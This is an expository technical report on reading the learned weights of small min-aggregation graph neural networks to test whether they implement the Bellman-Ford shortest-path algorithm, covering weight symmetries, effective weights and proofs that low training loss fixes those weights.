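# Reading the learned weights of small graph neural networks to test whether they carry out a known algorithm

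## Graph neural networks and the algorithms they resemble

A graph neural network is a neural network that takes a graph as input. It gives each node a vector (a list of numbers) and repeatedly updates that vector using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Such networks are used in areas from drug design to weather forecasting (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, 2026). Many classical graph algorithms work in a similar way, storing a value at each node and repeatedly revising it using the neighbours' values. The standard example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a method from the 1950s for finding shortest paths.

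A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights and biases, the numbers that training adjusts, and for most networks nobody knows in advance what those numbers should be. When a small graph neural network learns a task that a known algorithm solves, the resemblance lets researchers compare the learned numbers with the algorithm's rule. This work draws on neural algorithmic reasoning, the study of networks that carry out classical algorithms, and on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from the computation inside it.

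### What one layer computes

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge connects two nodes. On a road map, the towns are nodes and the roads are edges. Two nodes with an edge between them are neighbours. An edge can carry a number, such as the length of the road. Most papers call this number the edge's weight, but this report calls it the edge's length to avoid confusion with the network's weights.

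A graph neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer updates every node once. A message function first takes a neighbour's vector and the length of the connecting edge and turns them into a message. The aggregation, a fixed operation such as a sum or a minimum, then combines the messages from all the neighbours, and their order makes no difference. Finally an update function turns the node's old vector and the combined message into its new vector. For a node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$ the layer formula is

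$$h_v^{\text{new}} = U\Big(h_v,\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} M(h_u, w_{uv})\Big)$$

where $h_v$ is the vector of node $v$, $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$, $M$ is the message function, $\bigoplus$ is the aggregation and $U$ is the update function. The terms "message function" and "update function" come from Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, who brought at least eight existing models under one scheme of this kind. (In their version $M$ also sees the receiving node's own vector. Several papers on shortest paths call $M$ the aggregation function, which invites confusion with the fixed operation.)

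Training adjusts only $M$ and $U$. Each is usually a small, ordinary neural network made of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a learned constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5 turns the inputs 3 and 4 into 6 − 4 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the inputs 1 and 4 into zero, because their total is −1.5. A row of units computes $\text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, where the matrix $W$ holds the weights and the vector $b$ the biases, and the next row takes the result as its input.

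Each layer applies the same $M$ and $U$ to every node, so a network trained on graphs of six nodes will also run on graphs of two hundred, though it may not give good answers there. Information travels one edge per layer, so after two layers a node's vector can depend only on nodes at most two edges away.

### Bellman-Ford by hand

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the length of the shortest path from one chosen node, the source, to every other node. Each node holds an estimate $d_v$ of its distance from the source. In each round the algorithm replaces every estimate at once by

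$$d_v^{\text{new}} = \min_{u \in N(v)} \big( d_u + w_{uv} \big)$$

Here each node counts as its own neighbour at length zero, so the old estimate is always among the candidates.

An example graph has four nodes, S, A, B and C, with S as the source, and five edges: S–A of length 4, S–B of length 1, A–B of length 2, A–C of length 1 and B–C of length 6. At the start, S holds 0 and the other nodes hold 100, a large number that stands for "not yet reached".

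In the first round, the candidates for A are its own 100 + 0, 0 + 4 through S, 100 + 2 through B, and 100 + 1 through C. The smallest is 4, so A takes that value. The same rule gives B the value 0 + 1 = 1. C has no edge to S, so its smallest candidate is its own 100 and its value doesn't change.

The second round starts from those values. The candidates for A are 4 + 0, 0 + 4, 1 + 2 and 100 + 1, and its estimate drops to 3 because the path through B is shorter than the direct edge. The candidates for C are 100 + 0, 4 + 1 and 1 + 6, so its estimate becomes 5.

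| | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

After two rounds C holds 5, but its true distance is 4, along the path S–B–A–C (1 + 2 + 1). That path uses three edges, and after $k$ rounds a node holds the length of the shortest path with at most $k$ edges. The third round therefore lowers C to 4, and later rounds change nothing.

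Two conventions in this example matter when a network has to imitate it. First, the placeholder must be large enough. If it were 2, node A would keep the value 2 forever, which is shorter than any real path from S to A. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, therefore require a number greater than the sum of all edge lengths, which here is 14. Second, each node needs a zero-length link to itself. Without it, S would lose its 0 in the first round and end up with 101.

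### The two formulas side by side

Choose the minimum as the aggregation and the layer formula becomes that of a min-aggregation network, the architecture that Nerem and colleagues study:

$$\text{Bellman-Ford:}\quad d_v^{\text{new}} = \min_{u \in N(v)} \big( d_u + w_{uv} \big)$$

$$\text{Layer:}\quad h_v^{\text{new}} = U\Big(h_v,\ \min_{u \in N(v)} M(h_u, w_{uv})\Big)$$

| In the algorithm | In the layer | Where it comes from |
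|---|---|---|
| Distance estimate $d_v$ | An entry of the vector $h_v$ | Input at the start, computed afterwards |
| The sum $d_u + w_{uv}$ | Message function $M$ | Training |
| Smallest over the neighbours | Aggregation | The designer's choice |
| Storing the result | Update function $U$ | Training |
| One round | One layer | The designer's choice |

A single unit is enough for each learned part in the simplest case. Let $M$ be $\text{ReLU}(1 \cdot h_u + 1 \cdot w_{uv} + 0)$, and let $U$ give weight 1 to the combined message and weight 0 to the old vector, with bias 0. Distances and lengths are never negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and the layer performs the Bellman-Ford update exactly. Many other weight settings also do this. Departures from such settings cause specific errors. If the bias in $M$ were 0.5 instead of 0, every estimate in the example would be too high by exactly 1 after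 two rounds. If the weight on the edge length were 0.9, the error would grow with the length of the path.

Because each node has a zero-length link to itself, the minimum over neighbours already includes the node's old estimate, and $U$ doesn't have to compare the two. Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023), in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, write the algorithm with the old estimate as a separate term, $\min(d_v, \min_u (d_u + w_{uv}))$. A layer that implements this version needs an update function that takes a minimum itself. ReLU units can do this, since $\min(a, b) = b - \text{ReLU}(b - a)$, but the weights to look for are different.

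Much of the resemblance is there before training begins, because the designer chooses the minimum as the aggregation and sets the number of rounds. Robinson (2023) remarks in a lecture for Stanford's *CS224W* that with this choice the learned part "only needs to learn linear function", meaning a weighted sum. If the aggregation were a sum, the learned functions would have to approximate the minimum as well. Using a maximum is a smaller change because, as Mirjanić and colleagues point out, flipping the sign of the messages before and after aggregation turns a maximum into a minimum.

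### Where the idea of matching came from

The idea of matching an architecture to an algorithm began as an explanation of why some networks learn a task from fewer examples than others. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, called the match algorithmic alignment. A network made of $n$ modules aligns with an algorithm if there are $n$ functions that, put in the modules' places, make the network carry out the algorithm. Alignment is good when $n$ times the number of training examples needed to learn the hardest of those functions is small. For shortest paths, a graph neural network has to learn only the step inside the algorithm's loop, whereas a plain network that takes in the whole graph at once also has to learn the loop. Xu and colleagues proved that better alignment lowers the number of examples that suffice, though in a simplified setting where the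 modules train one after another on correct intermediate answers. They used Bellman-Ford as an example of dynamic programming, the family of methods that solve a problem by building on solutions to smaller versions of it. Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, later set out to make the connection between graph neural networks and dynamic programming precise. Also in 2019, Veličković, Ying and colleagues, in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, trained networks to reproduce every step of an algorithm. After each round of Bellman-Ford, the network had to output the current distances and each node's predecessor, the neighbour through which the best path arrives.

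### What it means to have learned the algorithm

Alignment describes an architecture before training, so it doesn't establish what a particular trained network computes. The usual evidence for that, a score on test graphs, can mislead. Veličković and colleagues trained one version of their network on predecessors alone, without the intermediate results. On test graphs of 20 nodes, it got 95.56% of predecessors right at the last step, close to the 96.84% of the version trained on every step. Averaged over all the steps, however, it agreed with Bellman-Ford on only 78.97%, compared with 97.13% for the other version. That gap is not very surprising, since the network wasn't trained to match the steps, but the final scores on those graphs barely reflect it. On graphs of 100 nodes, the final scores differed more, at 78.84% and 88.79%. Veličković and colleagues warn that last-step performance gives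 "no indication of faithfulness to the original algorithm".

Researchers look at a network's weights because testing it on larger graphs does not always show whether it carries out a known algorithm. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a min-aggregation network on shortest paths and on reachability, the question of whether a path from the source to a node exists. The training graphs had at most six nodes and the test graphs up to 200, and the network's reachability answers were all correct. But its weights showed that it had no separate search for reachable nodes and took the answer from its distance estimate. He, Jenne and colleagues call this shortcut "invisible even to a large out-of-distribution test set", meaning a test on graphs unlike those in training.

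The statement that a network "has learned Bellman-Ford" can carry at least three meanings, and people often run them together.

In the weakest sense, a network carries out an algorithm if the two give the same outputs on the tested inputs. A test score measures only this agreement. Suppose a message function computes $d_u + w_{uv} - \text{ReLU}(w_{uv} - 10)$. It matches Bellman-Ford on edges of length 10 or less, but it counts an edge of length 15 as 10. Veličković and colleagues drew their edge lengths from 0.2 to 1. The faulty function would get a perfect score on any test set with edge lengths in that range, regardless of the number or size of the graphs.

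A much stronger claim is that the two are the same function on all inputs. Nerem and colleagues limit "all" to graphs whose edge lengths add up to less than the placeholder. That class is still infinite, with graphs of every size, so no finite set of tests can cover it. Wittig and colleagues observe that most existing theory doesn't cover all inputs either, because it bounds the error on graphs like those in training. They look for worst-case guarantees, which bound the error on every permitted input. The weights are useful here because substituting them into the layer formula gives an explicit expression that one can compare with the Bellman-Ford update by algebra. For the faulty message function above, that expression would show the extra ReLU term.

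Whether a network goes through the same intermediate steps as an algorithm is a separate question, since two procedures can agree on every input and still take different steps. Dijkstra's algorithm, another classical method, finds the same distances as Bellman-Ford whenever no length is negative, but it deals with one node at a time, nearest first. On the four-node graph, its estimate for C goes from 100 to 7 to 4, while Bellman-Ford's goes from 100 to 5 to 4. Trained networks may also reach an algorithm's answers by different steps. On a shortest-path game that takes Bellman-Ford seven rounds, Xu and colleagues found that networks with four layers scored 94% and networks with seven layers scored 95%. Four layers cannot carry out seven textbook rounds, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the shorter network matches an optimised version of the algorithm.

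Test graphs can show a network's individual steps, though not its whole function, and Mirjanić and colleagues used them to study a trained network. Its answers were closer to those of true Bellman-Ford than to those of three deliberately faulty variants, one of which compared single edges instead of whole distances. But almost all of its wrong final answers had been right at some earlier step, whereas Bellman-Ford never finishes on a wrong answer after holding the right one. Such observations require a rule for reading the algorithm's quantities out of the network, because a node's vector may have many entries, and the distance may be in only one of them, scaled by some factor, or spread over several. Veličković and colleagues, and later Mirjanić and colleagues, avoided this problem by training their networks to output the intermediate results. If a network was trained only on final distances,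 the rule has to come from its weights.

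## Different weights that compute the same update

Setting every weight to 1 and every bias to 0 is one of infinitely many ways to perform the Bellman-Ford update exactly, and there is no particular reason to expect training to arrive at that one. Comparing a trained network with the algorithm therefore requires knowing which combinations of weights and biases the algorithm fixes and which it leaves free.

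### One layer with five parameters

Nerem and colleagues begin with what is perhaps the simplest graph neural network that can compute shortest paths. Its message function and its update function are one unit each, so a layer has five parameters:

$$h_v = \text{ReLU}\Big(r \cdot \min_{u \in N(v)} \text{ReLU}\big(p\, d_u + q\, w_{uv} + b_1\big) + b_2\Big)$$

The input weight $p$ multiplies the neighbour's estimate, and the input weight $q$ multiplies the edge length. The output weight is $r$, and the biases are $b_1$ and $b_2$. The update function ignores the node's old vector, which the zero-length link makes unnecessary.

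Suppose first that $r$ is positive and that neither ReLU ever receives a negative number, so that both can be dropped. Multiplying all candidates by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change which one is smallest. So $r$ and $b_2$ can move inside the minimum:

$$h_v = \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(rp\, d_u + rq\, w_{uv} + (r b_1 + b_2)\big)$$

This is the Bellman-Ford update if

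$$rp = 1, \qquad rq = 1, \qquad r b_1 + b_2 = 0.$$

The conditions $rp = 1$, $rq = 1$ and $r b_1 + b_2 = 0$ are all necessary. For a node joined to the source by a single edge of length $\ell$, the layer outputs $rq\,\ell + (r b_1 + b_2)$, and the right answer is $\ell$. Two different lengths are enough to force $rq = 1$ and $r b_1 + b_2 = 0$. In the same way, a neighbour with estimate $d$ at the other end of a zero-length edge forces $rp = 1$.

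(Readers who check this against the 2025 preprint by Nerem and colleagues will find typing slips. The main text prints one of the two products twice and leaves out the other. It also gives zero biases and three equal weights as a solution, which works only if the weights are all 1, since three weights of 2 would quadruple every distance. The appendix has the right conditions.)

The products $rp$ and $rq$ are effective weights, each the overall factor by which the layer scales one of its inputs. The sum $r b_1 + b_2$ is the combined bias, the amount the layer adds to every distance. Either bias can be non-zero without causing an error, because the other can cancel it.

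For example, let the input weights be 2 and 2, the output weight 0.5, and the biases 3 and −1.5. None of these numbers matches the algorithm's weights of 1 and bias of 0, but the effective weights are both 0.5 · 2 = 1 and the combined bias is 0.5 · 3 − 1.5 = 0. In the first round on the four-node graph, node A has the candidates 100, 4, 102 and 101. The message function turns them into 203, 11, 207 and 205. The minimum is 11, and the output is 0.5 · 11 − 1.5 = 4, which is the correct minimum of the original candidates.

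Swapping the signs of the biases, to −3 and 1.5, keeps all three equations true, but the inner ReLU now replaces some negative values with 0. A true distance of 1 gives 2 · 1 − 3 = −1, which becomes 0, so the layer outputs 1.5. A true distance of 2 gives 1, so the layer outputs 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, which is correct. In general, when the equations hold with $r$ positive and $b_1$ negative, the layer outputs either the true distance or $b_2$, whichever is larger. The source's distance of 0 therefore also becomes 1.5. The error then spreads to longer distances. In the second round, A receives 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 through B, where Bellman-Ford gets 3. On a graph whose edges are all longer than 1.5, the first round would show no mistake except at the source.

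The equations can hold with a negative output weight, provided the input weights are also negative. With $p = q = -2$, $r = -0.5$, $b_1 = 300$ and $b_2 = 150$, shorter candidates produce larger messages, so the minimum picks the longest candidate and A ends up with 102. The table shows the output of all four settings after one round from the usual start (0 at S and 100 elsewhere).

| Input weights | Output weight | Biases | S | A | B | C |
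|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| 2, 2 | 0.5 | 3, −1.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| 2, 2 | 0.5 | −3, 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 100 |
| −2, −2 | −0.5 | 300, 150 | 104 | 102 | 106 | 106 |

An exact update therefore requires a positive $r$ and a nonnegative $b_1$ as well as the three equations. The third and fourth settings would pass a check of the products alone.

### Layers that use different units of distance

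A second layer allows more variation in the weights, because the training loss depends only on the final output. The first layer can scale distances by any positive factor, as long as the second layer reverses the scaling.

Say the first layer has effective weight $a$ on both the neighbour's estimate and the edge length, with $a$ positive. It then outputs $a$ times the correct distance. The second layer receives these scaled distances, but it reads the edge lengths afresh from the graph, in the original unit. To add the two correctly it needs effective weight $1/a$ on the neighbour's value and 1 on the edge length:

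$$\min_{u \in N(v)} \Big(\tfrac{1}{a} \cdot a\, d_u + 1 \cdot w_{uv}\Big) = \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(d_u + w_{uv}\big)$$

With $a = 2$, the four nodes hold 0, 8, 2 and 200 after the first layer instead of 0, 4, 1 and 100. In the second layer, the candidates for A are 8/2 + 0, 0/2 + 4, 2/2 + 2 and 200/2 + 1, and the smallest is 3. The candidates for C are 100, 5 and 7, so C gets 5. Both values match the second round of Bellman-Ford, although three of the four effective weights are 2, 2 and 0.5. If someone changed the second layer's 0.5 to 1, thinking it was an error, A would come out as 4 instead of 3.

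Nerem and colleagues look for this pattern in the training curves of their two-layer networks. They also consider two layers trained on only one round of the algorithm. In that case, the first layer can do the whole update with its result scaled by a factor of $a$, and the second only has to multiply each node's value by $1/a$.

The rule extends to any depth. Let layer $k$ output distances multiplied by a positive number $s_k$, with $s_0 = 1$ for the input and $s_K = 1$ for the last layer's output. The layer's effective weights must then be $s_k / s_{k-1}$ on the neighbour's value and $s_k$ on the edge length. With three layers and intermediate scales of 2 and 5, the weights on the neighbours' values are 2, 2.5 and 0.2, and those on the edge lengths are 2, 5 and 1. A network of $K$ layers has $K - 1$ free scale factors. Whatever their values, the weights on the neighbours' values multiply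 to 1, so we can check that product against the algorithm even when we can't check any single layer.

Biases can also cancel between layers. Suppose the first layer doubles every distance and then adds 3, so that the four nodes hold 3, 11, 5 and 203. If the second layer halves the neighbours' values and has a combined bias of −1.5, A gets 5/2 + 2 − 1.5 = 3 again. Neither layer has a combined bias of 0, but the second layer halves the first layer's bias, and 3/2 − 1.5 = 0. In a stack of layers, one therefore has to convert the biases to the unit of the final output before adding them.

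### Rescaling, reordering and splitting units

In practice, message and update functions are wider than one unit. Those in the main experiments of Nerem and colleagues each have 64 hidden units. The extra width introduces the general symmetries of ReLU networks, which are changes to the weights that don't change the computed function.

Rescaling works because $\text{ReLU}(\lambda z) = \lambda\, \text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\lambda$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ leaves the values that reach the next row of units unchanged. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the rule for deep networks, where the weight between two units is multiplied by the ratio of their factors and a bias is multiplied only by its own unit's factor. Changing two input weights from 1 to 2 and the output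 weight from 1 to 0.5 is a rescaling with $\lambda = 2$. The factor $a$ between two layers is also a rescaling, with the first layer's output as the rescaled unit. The edge lengths in the second layer don't pass through that unit, so their weight stays at 1.

A simpler change is to reorder the units in a row, which leaves the update the same if each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts $d$ free scale factors and $d!$ orderings for a row of $d$ hidden units. For 64 units, that is about $10^{89}$ orderings. This matters in practice, since He and colleagues found functionally identical circuits in different units when they trained from different random starts.

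One unit can also be replaced by several copies that divide its outgoing weights between them, either equally or in proportions such as 0.9 and 0.1. In ReLU networks, a unit can instead be split by scaling its incoming weights, as *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes. Each new unit keeps the original outgoing weights, but its incoming weights and bias are all multiplied by the same positive factor, and the factors for the new units add up to 1. A network may also contain units that do nothing. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) constructs them by adding units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

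These changes look quite different in a plot of weights:

| Change | Single entries | Effective weights in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale a hidden unit | Incoming weights and bias grow, outgoing weights shrink, or the reverse | Stay the same |
| Reorder hidden units | The same values appear in other positions | The same products appear in other positions |
| Split a hidden unit | Several values take the place of one | Several products appear, which add up to the old one |
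| Add a unit with zero outgoing weight | New values of any size appear | New products appear, all zero |

All four changes also work in a min-aggregation network, because the minimum acts on each message entry separately and commutes with multiplication by a positive number. But the minimum of a sum can differ from the sum of the minimums, which limits how a message can be split. Suppose one message entry carries only the neighbour's estimate, another only the edge length, and the update function adds the two. The effective weights are 1 and 1, as in Bellman-Ford. But in the second round on the four-node graph, the smallest estimate around A is 0 (at S) and the smallest length is also 0 (A's link to itself), so the layer outputs 0 instead of 3. The network has to add the estimate and the length before it takes the minimum, so a test must match their effective weights entry by entry, not just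 add them up over the whole layer.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether the symmetries it catalogues connect two ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The test groups hidden units whose incoming weights and biases are multiples of one another. For each group, it multiplies the length of each unit's incoming vector by the unit's outgoing weights and adds up the results. For example, a unit with incoming weights 3 and 4, no bias and an outgoing weight of 2 contributes 5 · 2 = 10. Two copies of that unit with outgoing weights 1.8 and 0.2 contribute the same total, 9 + 1 = 10, and so does one unit with incoming weights 6 and 8, no bias and an outgoing weight of 1, since 10 · 1 = 10. The symmetries connect the two networks if and only if all the group sums match and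 the linear parts of the two functions match.

Examining the hidden units' activity instead of their weights does not avoid the problem. Theiss and colleagues show that two networks computing the same function can have nearly unrelated patterns of similarity between their hidden activities, and that the amount these patterns can differ grows with the number of units until it reaches a limit.

Two networks can compute the same function even when rescaling and reordering don't turn one's weights into the other's, as when a first bias of 3 is traded against a second bias of −1.5. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that a substantial part of the space of possible weights has no symmetries besides rescaling and reordering, but reports that it is unknown in which cases this holds. So if no known symmetry relates two networks' weights, that is only weak evidence that the networks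 compute different functions.

A penalty on the size of the weights removes much of this freedom. Under conditions that Theiss and colleagues state, the weights with the smallest sum of squares contain no idle or mutually cancelling units. But a penalty doesn't generally push the weights towards 1. In the five-parameter network with zero biases, an exact update requires $p = q = 1/r$, so the absolute weights add up to $2/r + r$. This total is smallest at $r = \sqrt{2}$, where the input weights are about 0.71, the output weight is about 1.41, and the total is about 2.83. The total is 3 when every weight is 1, so an L1 penalty pulls the network away from that solution. An L0 penalty is the same for both solutions, because each has three non-zero weights.

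### Reading a trained layer

An early experiment by He and colleagues shows what real entries look like. They trained a min-aggregation network on graphs without zero-length links, so the update function had to compare a node's own estimate, $x_{\text{self}}$, with the best offer from its neighbours, $x_{\text{nbr}}$. One part of the trained update function computes

$$0.9620 \cdot \text{ReLU}\big(0.5905\, x_{\text{nbr}} - 0.6102\, x_{\text{self}}\big)$$

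Multiplying out the weights gives effective weights of 0.5681 and −0.5870 when the ReLU is active, and 0 for both when it isn't. The learned numbers don't appear in Bellman-Ford, but up to a common factor the result is roughly $\text{ReLU}(x_{\text{nbr}} - x_{\text{self}})$, the term that ReLU units need to take a minimum. A later unit can undo the common factor, so the factor is not evidence for or against the algorithm.

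Rescaling this unit cannot remove the 3% gap between 0.5905 and 0.6102, because rescaling changes both weights by the same factor. But the comparison would be exact if the message function delivered $x_{\text{nbr}}$ about 3% too large. Deciding whether the gap is an error therefore requires tracing the whole computation from the graph's inputs to this unit.

A layer whose message and update functions have one row of units each can be compared with the algorithm one message entry at a time. Entry $k$ has input weights $p_k$ and $q_k$, bias $b_k$ and output weight $r_k$. If its input weights are equal and positive and its bias isn't negative, the entry passes on a scaled copy of the Bellman-Ford candidate plus a constant. In a single-layer network, the sum of $r_k p_k$ over all such entries should be 1, and the sum of $r_k b_k$ plus the update function's own bias should be 0. In a stack of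 layers, the first sum only has to match the scale used by the neighbouring layers. The individual values of $p_k$, $r_k$ and $b_k$ have no counterpart in the algorithm.

The sparsest exact solution is easier to recognise. In the one-layer network with 64 hidden units, Nerem and colleagues expect both products to equal 1 for a single $k$, and every other product and every bias to be zero. A layer that matches this description performs the update exactly, but a layer with products of 0.9 and 0.1, or biases of 3 and −1.5, may also do so.

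## Proofs that a low training loss fixes the weights

Two papers prove that, under certain conditions, a network with a low enough training loss on a few small graphs must be close to the sparsest exact solution. Its effective weights are then close to those of Bellman-Ford, and it works on graphs of any size. The proofs hold regardless of how the network reached these weights, but they don't show that training will find them.

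### Eight small graphs for five parameters

Nerem and colleagues start with the one-layer network that has input weights $p$ and $q$, output weight $r$ and biases $b_1$ and $b_2$. Their training set has eight paths. Four have a single edge, of length 2, 4, 6 or 8, with the source at one end and the placeholder at the other. The correct output at the far node is the edge's length. The other four have two edges, the first of length 10, 12, 14 or 16 and the second of length 0. These start from the state after one round, so the middle node already has its distance, and the correct output at the far node is that same distance.

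Theorem 2.2 supposes that the output at every node of the eight paths is within $\epsilon/20$ of the right value, for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. Then on every graph whose edge lengths add up to less than the placeholder, the output $h_v$ satisfies

$$(1-\epsilon)\, d_v - \epsilon \;\le\; h_v \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)\, d_v + \epsilon$$

where $d_v$ is the correct result of one Bellman-Ford round. For example, errors below 0.005 on the eight paths guarantee errors of at most 10% plus 0.1 everywhere else.

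The proof needs four lengths of each kind because the minimum and the ReLU can each spoil one. On a single edge of length $a$, with placeholder $\beta$, the far node gets

$$\text{ReLU}\big(r \cdot \min\{\text{ReLU}(p\beta + b_1),\ \text{ReLU}(q a + b_1)\} + b_2\big)$$

The output doesn't depend on $a$ if the placeholder's message is the minimum or if the inner ReLU replaces the source's message with 0. In each case, the output can be right for only one of the four lengths. That leaves at least two lengths at which the output is the straight line $rq\,a + (r b_1 + b_2)$. To be right at two points, the line must have slope 1 and intercept 0, so $rq = 1$ and $r b_1 + b_2 = 0$. The two-edge paths give $rp = 1$ in the same way. When the outputs are only nearly right, so are the slope and the intercept. The intercept is less certain because length 0 is some way from the training lengths, which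 leads to the factor of 20.

The same graphs rule out the two faulty settings that satisfy all three equations. With a negative output weight, the placeholder would win on all four single-edge paths. With a negative $b_1$, the source would hold $b_2$ instead of 0. (The published proof excludes this second case with an edge of length 0, which the training set doesn't contain, but the source node of any of the paths does the same job.)

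### Deep networks under an L0 penalty

A deep, wide network has far too many parameters for a handful of graphs to determine by fit alone. Theorem 2.3 therefore adds an L0 penalty. It covers min-aggregation networks with $L$ layers that have to learn $K$ rounds of Bellman-Ford, where $L$ is at least $K$. The message and update functions are ReLU networks of any width, with $m$ rows of units each. The loss is

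$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} |h_v - d_v| \;+\; \eta \cdot (\text{number of non-zero parameters})$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ training nodes that have a path from the source, and $\eta$ is the price of one non-zero parameter. (Nerem and colleagues write $M$ for $n$, but here $M$ is the message function.) The training set must contain the following graphs:

- a single edge of length 1, before any round;
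- a path with lengths 1 and 0, after one round;
- a ladder-shaped graph with $2K+2$ nodes, before any round;
- paths of $K+1$ edges, after one round, whose first edge has a whole-number length from 0 to $2K$. One later edge has length 0 or $2K+1$, and the rest have length 0.

For $K = 2$ this comes to 18 graphs with 71 nodes.

The theorem has two conditions. The price $\eta$ must be below $1/\big(2n(mL + mK + K)\big)$, and the loss must be within $\epsilon$ of its global minimum, where $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\eta$. If both hold, then on every graph in the class

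$$(1 - n\epsilon)\, d_v \;\le\; h_v \;\le\; (1 + n\epsilon)\, d_v$$

where $d_v$ is now the correct value after $K$ rounds. With two layers, two rounds and $m = 2$, the sum $mL + mK + K$ is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, so $\eta$ must be below 1/1420, or about 0.0007. Since $\epsilon$ is smaller still, $n\epsilon$ is below 1/20, and any network that meets the conditions is within 5% of the right distance on every graph. A larger training set forces $\eta$ down but leaves the 5% as it is.

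### Why the minimum has exactly ten non-zero parameters

The number $mL + mK + K$ is the smallest number of non-zero parameters with which the network can do the task. In the two-layer example, these parameters are distributed as follows.

| Part of the layer | Non-zero weights in one layer | In both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Message function, first row | 2 (neighbour's value and edge length) | 4 |
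| Message function, second row | 1 | 2 |
| Update function, first row | 1 | 2 |
| Update function, second row | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 10 |

Ten nonzero weights are enough, because setting them to 1 and all the others to 0 gives Bellman-Ford exactly. For the five-parameter network, the same formula gives three nonzero weights, $p$, $q$ and $r$. Each layer beyond the $K$ required by the task needs $m$ weights, because it only has to pass on each node's value.

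Two of the training graphs show that fewer non-zero weights are not enough. The first is the single edge, whose two nodes should end with the values 0 and 1. If any row of an update function had only zero weights, that function would give both nodes the same output. Every later layer would then do the same, so the nodes would finish with equal values. So each of the $L$ update functions needs at least $m$ non-zero weights.

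The ladder forces non-zero weights in the message functions. It has two sides, $v_0, \dots, v_K$ and $u_0, \dots, u_K$, and the source is $v_0$. Edges of length 0 join consecutive nodes on the same side, and diagonal edges of length 1 join $v_{k-1}$ to $u_k$ and $u_{k-1}$ to $v_k$. The correct distance is therefore 0 at $v_K$ and 1 at $u_K$. Apart from their links to themselves, $v_k$ and $u_k$ have the same neighbours and the same collection of edge lengths, and only the pairing of lengths with neighbours differs. A layer that ignores either the edge lengths or the neighbours' values therefore cannot separate $v_k$ from $u_k$. A layer that uses both can separate them only once $v_{k-1}$ and $u_{k-1}$ hold different values, so each such layer separates one more pair, and separating $v_K$ from $u_K$ takes $K$ of them. Each needs a non-zero weight in every row of its message function and a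 second one in the first row, which adds $mK + K$ non-zero weights to the total.

The penalty makes this minimum the exact number of non-zero parameters. A network with fewer than ten gives the same value to two nodes whose correct distances differ by 1. Their errors add up to at least 1, so the average error is at least $1/n$. The exact solution's total loss, including the penalty, is only $10\eta$, which is less than $1/(2n)$. A network with eleven or more non-zero parameters has a total loss at least $\eta$ higher than the exact solution's, and the theorem allows an excess of only $\epsilon$, which is smaller than $\eta$. Every network that meets the conditions therefore has exactly ten non-zero parameters, arranged as in the table, and all its biases are exactly zero.

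### From ten weights to three products

With so few weights, each layer has a single route from input to output. A node's vector has at most one non-zero entry, and the width of the network stops mattering. Negative weights are also impossible. In a row with one non-zero weight and no bias, a negative weight would turn every input into 0, and the two smallest training paths exclude negative weights in the first row of a message function. The whole network then shrinks to $K$ steps of the form

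$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u \in N(v)} \big( h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k\, w_{uv} \big)$$

with one node factor $\mu_k$ and one edge factor $\nu_k$ per step. In terms of effective weights, step $k$ has $\mu_k$ on the neighbour's value and $\mu_k \nu_k$ on the edge length. Any extra layers only multiply by a constant, which the proof absorbs into the factors.

By the end, the network has multiplied a node's starting value by all the node factors, and an edge length that enters at step $k$ by $\nu_k \mu_k \mu_{k+1} \cdots \mu_K$. For Bellman-Ford all of these products must equal 1. With two steps there are three conditions:

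$$\mu_1\mu_2 = 1, \qquad \nu_1\mu_1\mu_2 = 1, \qquad \nu_2\mu_2 = 1.$$

The two-layer network that doubles distances and then halves them has $\mu_1 = 2$, $\mu_2 = 0.5$, $\nu_1 = 1$ and $\nu_2 = 2$, and it satisfies all three.

The errors on the long training paths limit how far these products can be from 1. Since the average error is at most $\epsilon$, the error at any single node is at most $n\epsilon$. If two paths differ only in one later edge, which has length 0 in one and $2K+1$ in the other, the correct distances at the far end differ by $2K+1$, and the network's outputs differ by $2K+1$ times the product for that edge. Each output can be off by up to $n\epsilon$, so the product is within $2n\epsilon/(2K+1)$ of 1. (The first edge takes $2K+1$ different lengths because a minimum along the path might select the placeholder. Nerem and colleagues show that this can affect at most $K$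 of those lengths for each setting of the later edge, so at least one length works for both.) One path is enough to bound the product of the node factors. If its first edge has length $2K$ and the others 0, the output is $2K$ times the product, which is therefore within $n\epsilon/(2K)$ of 1.

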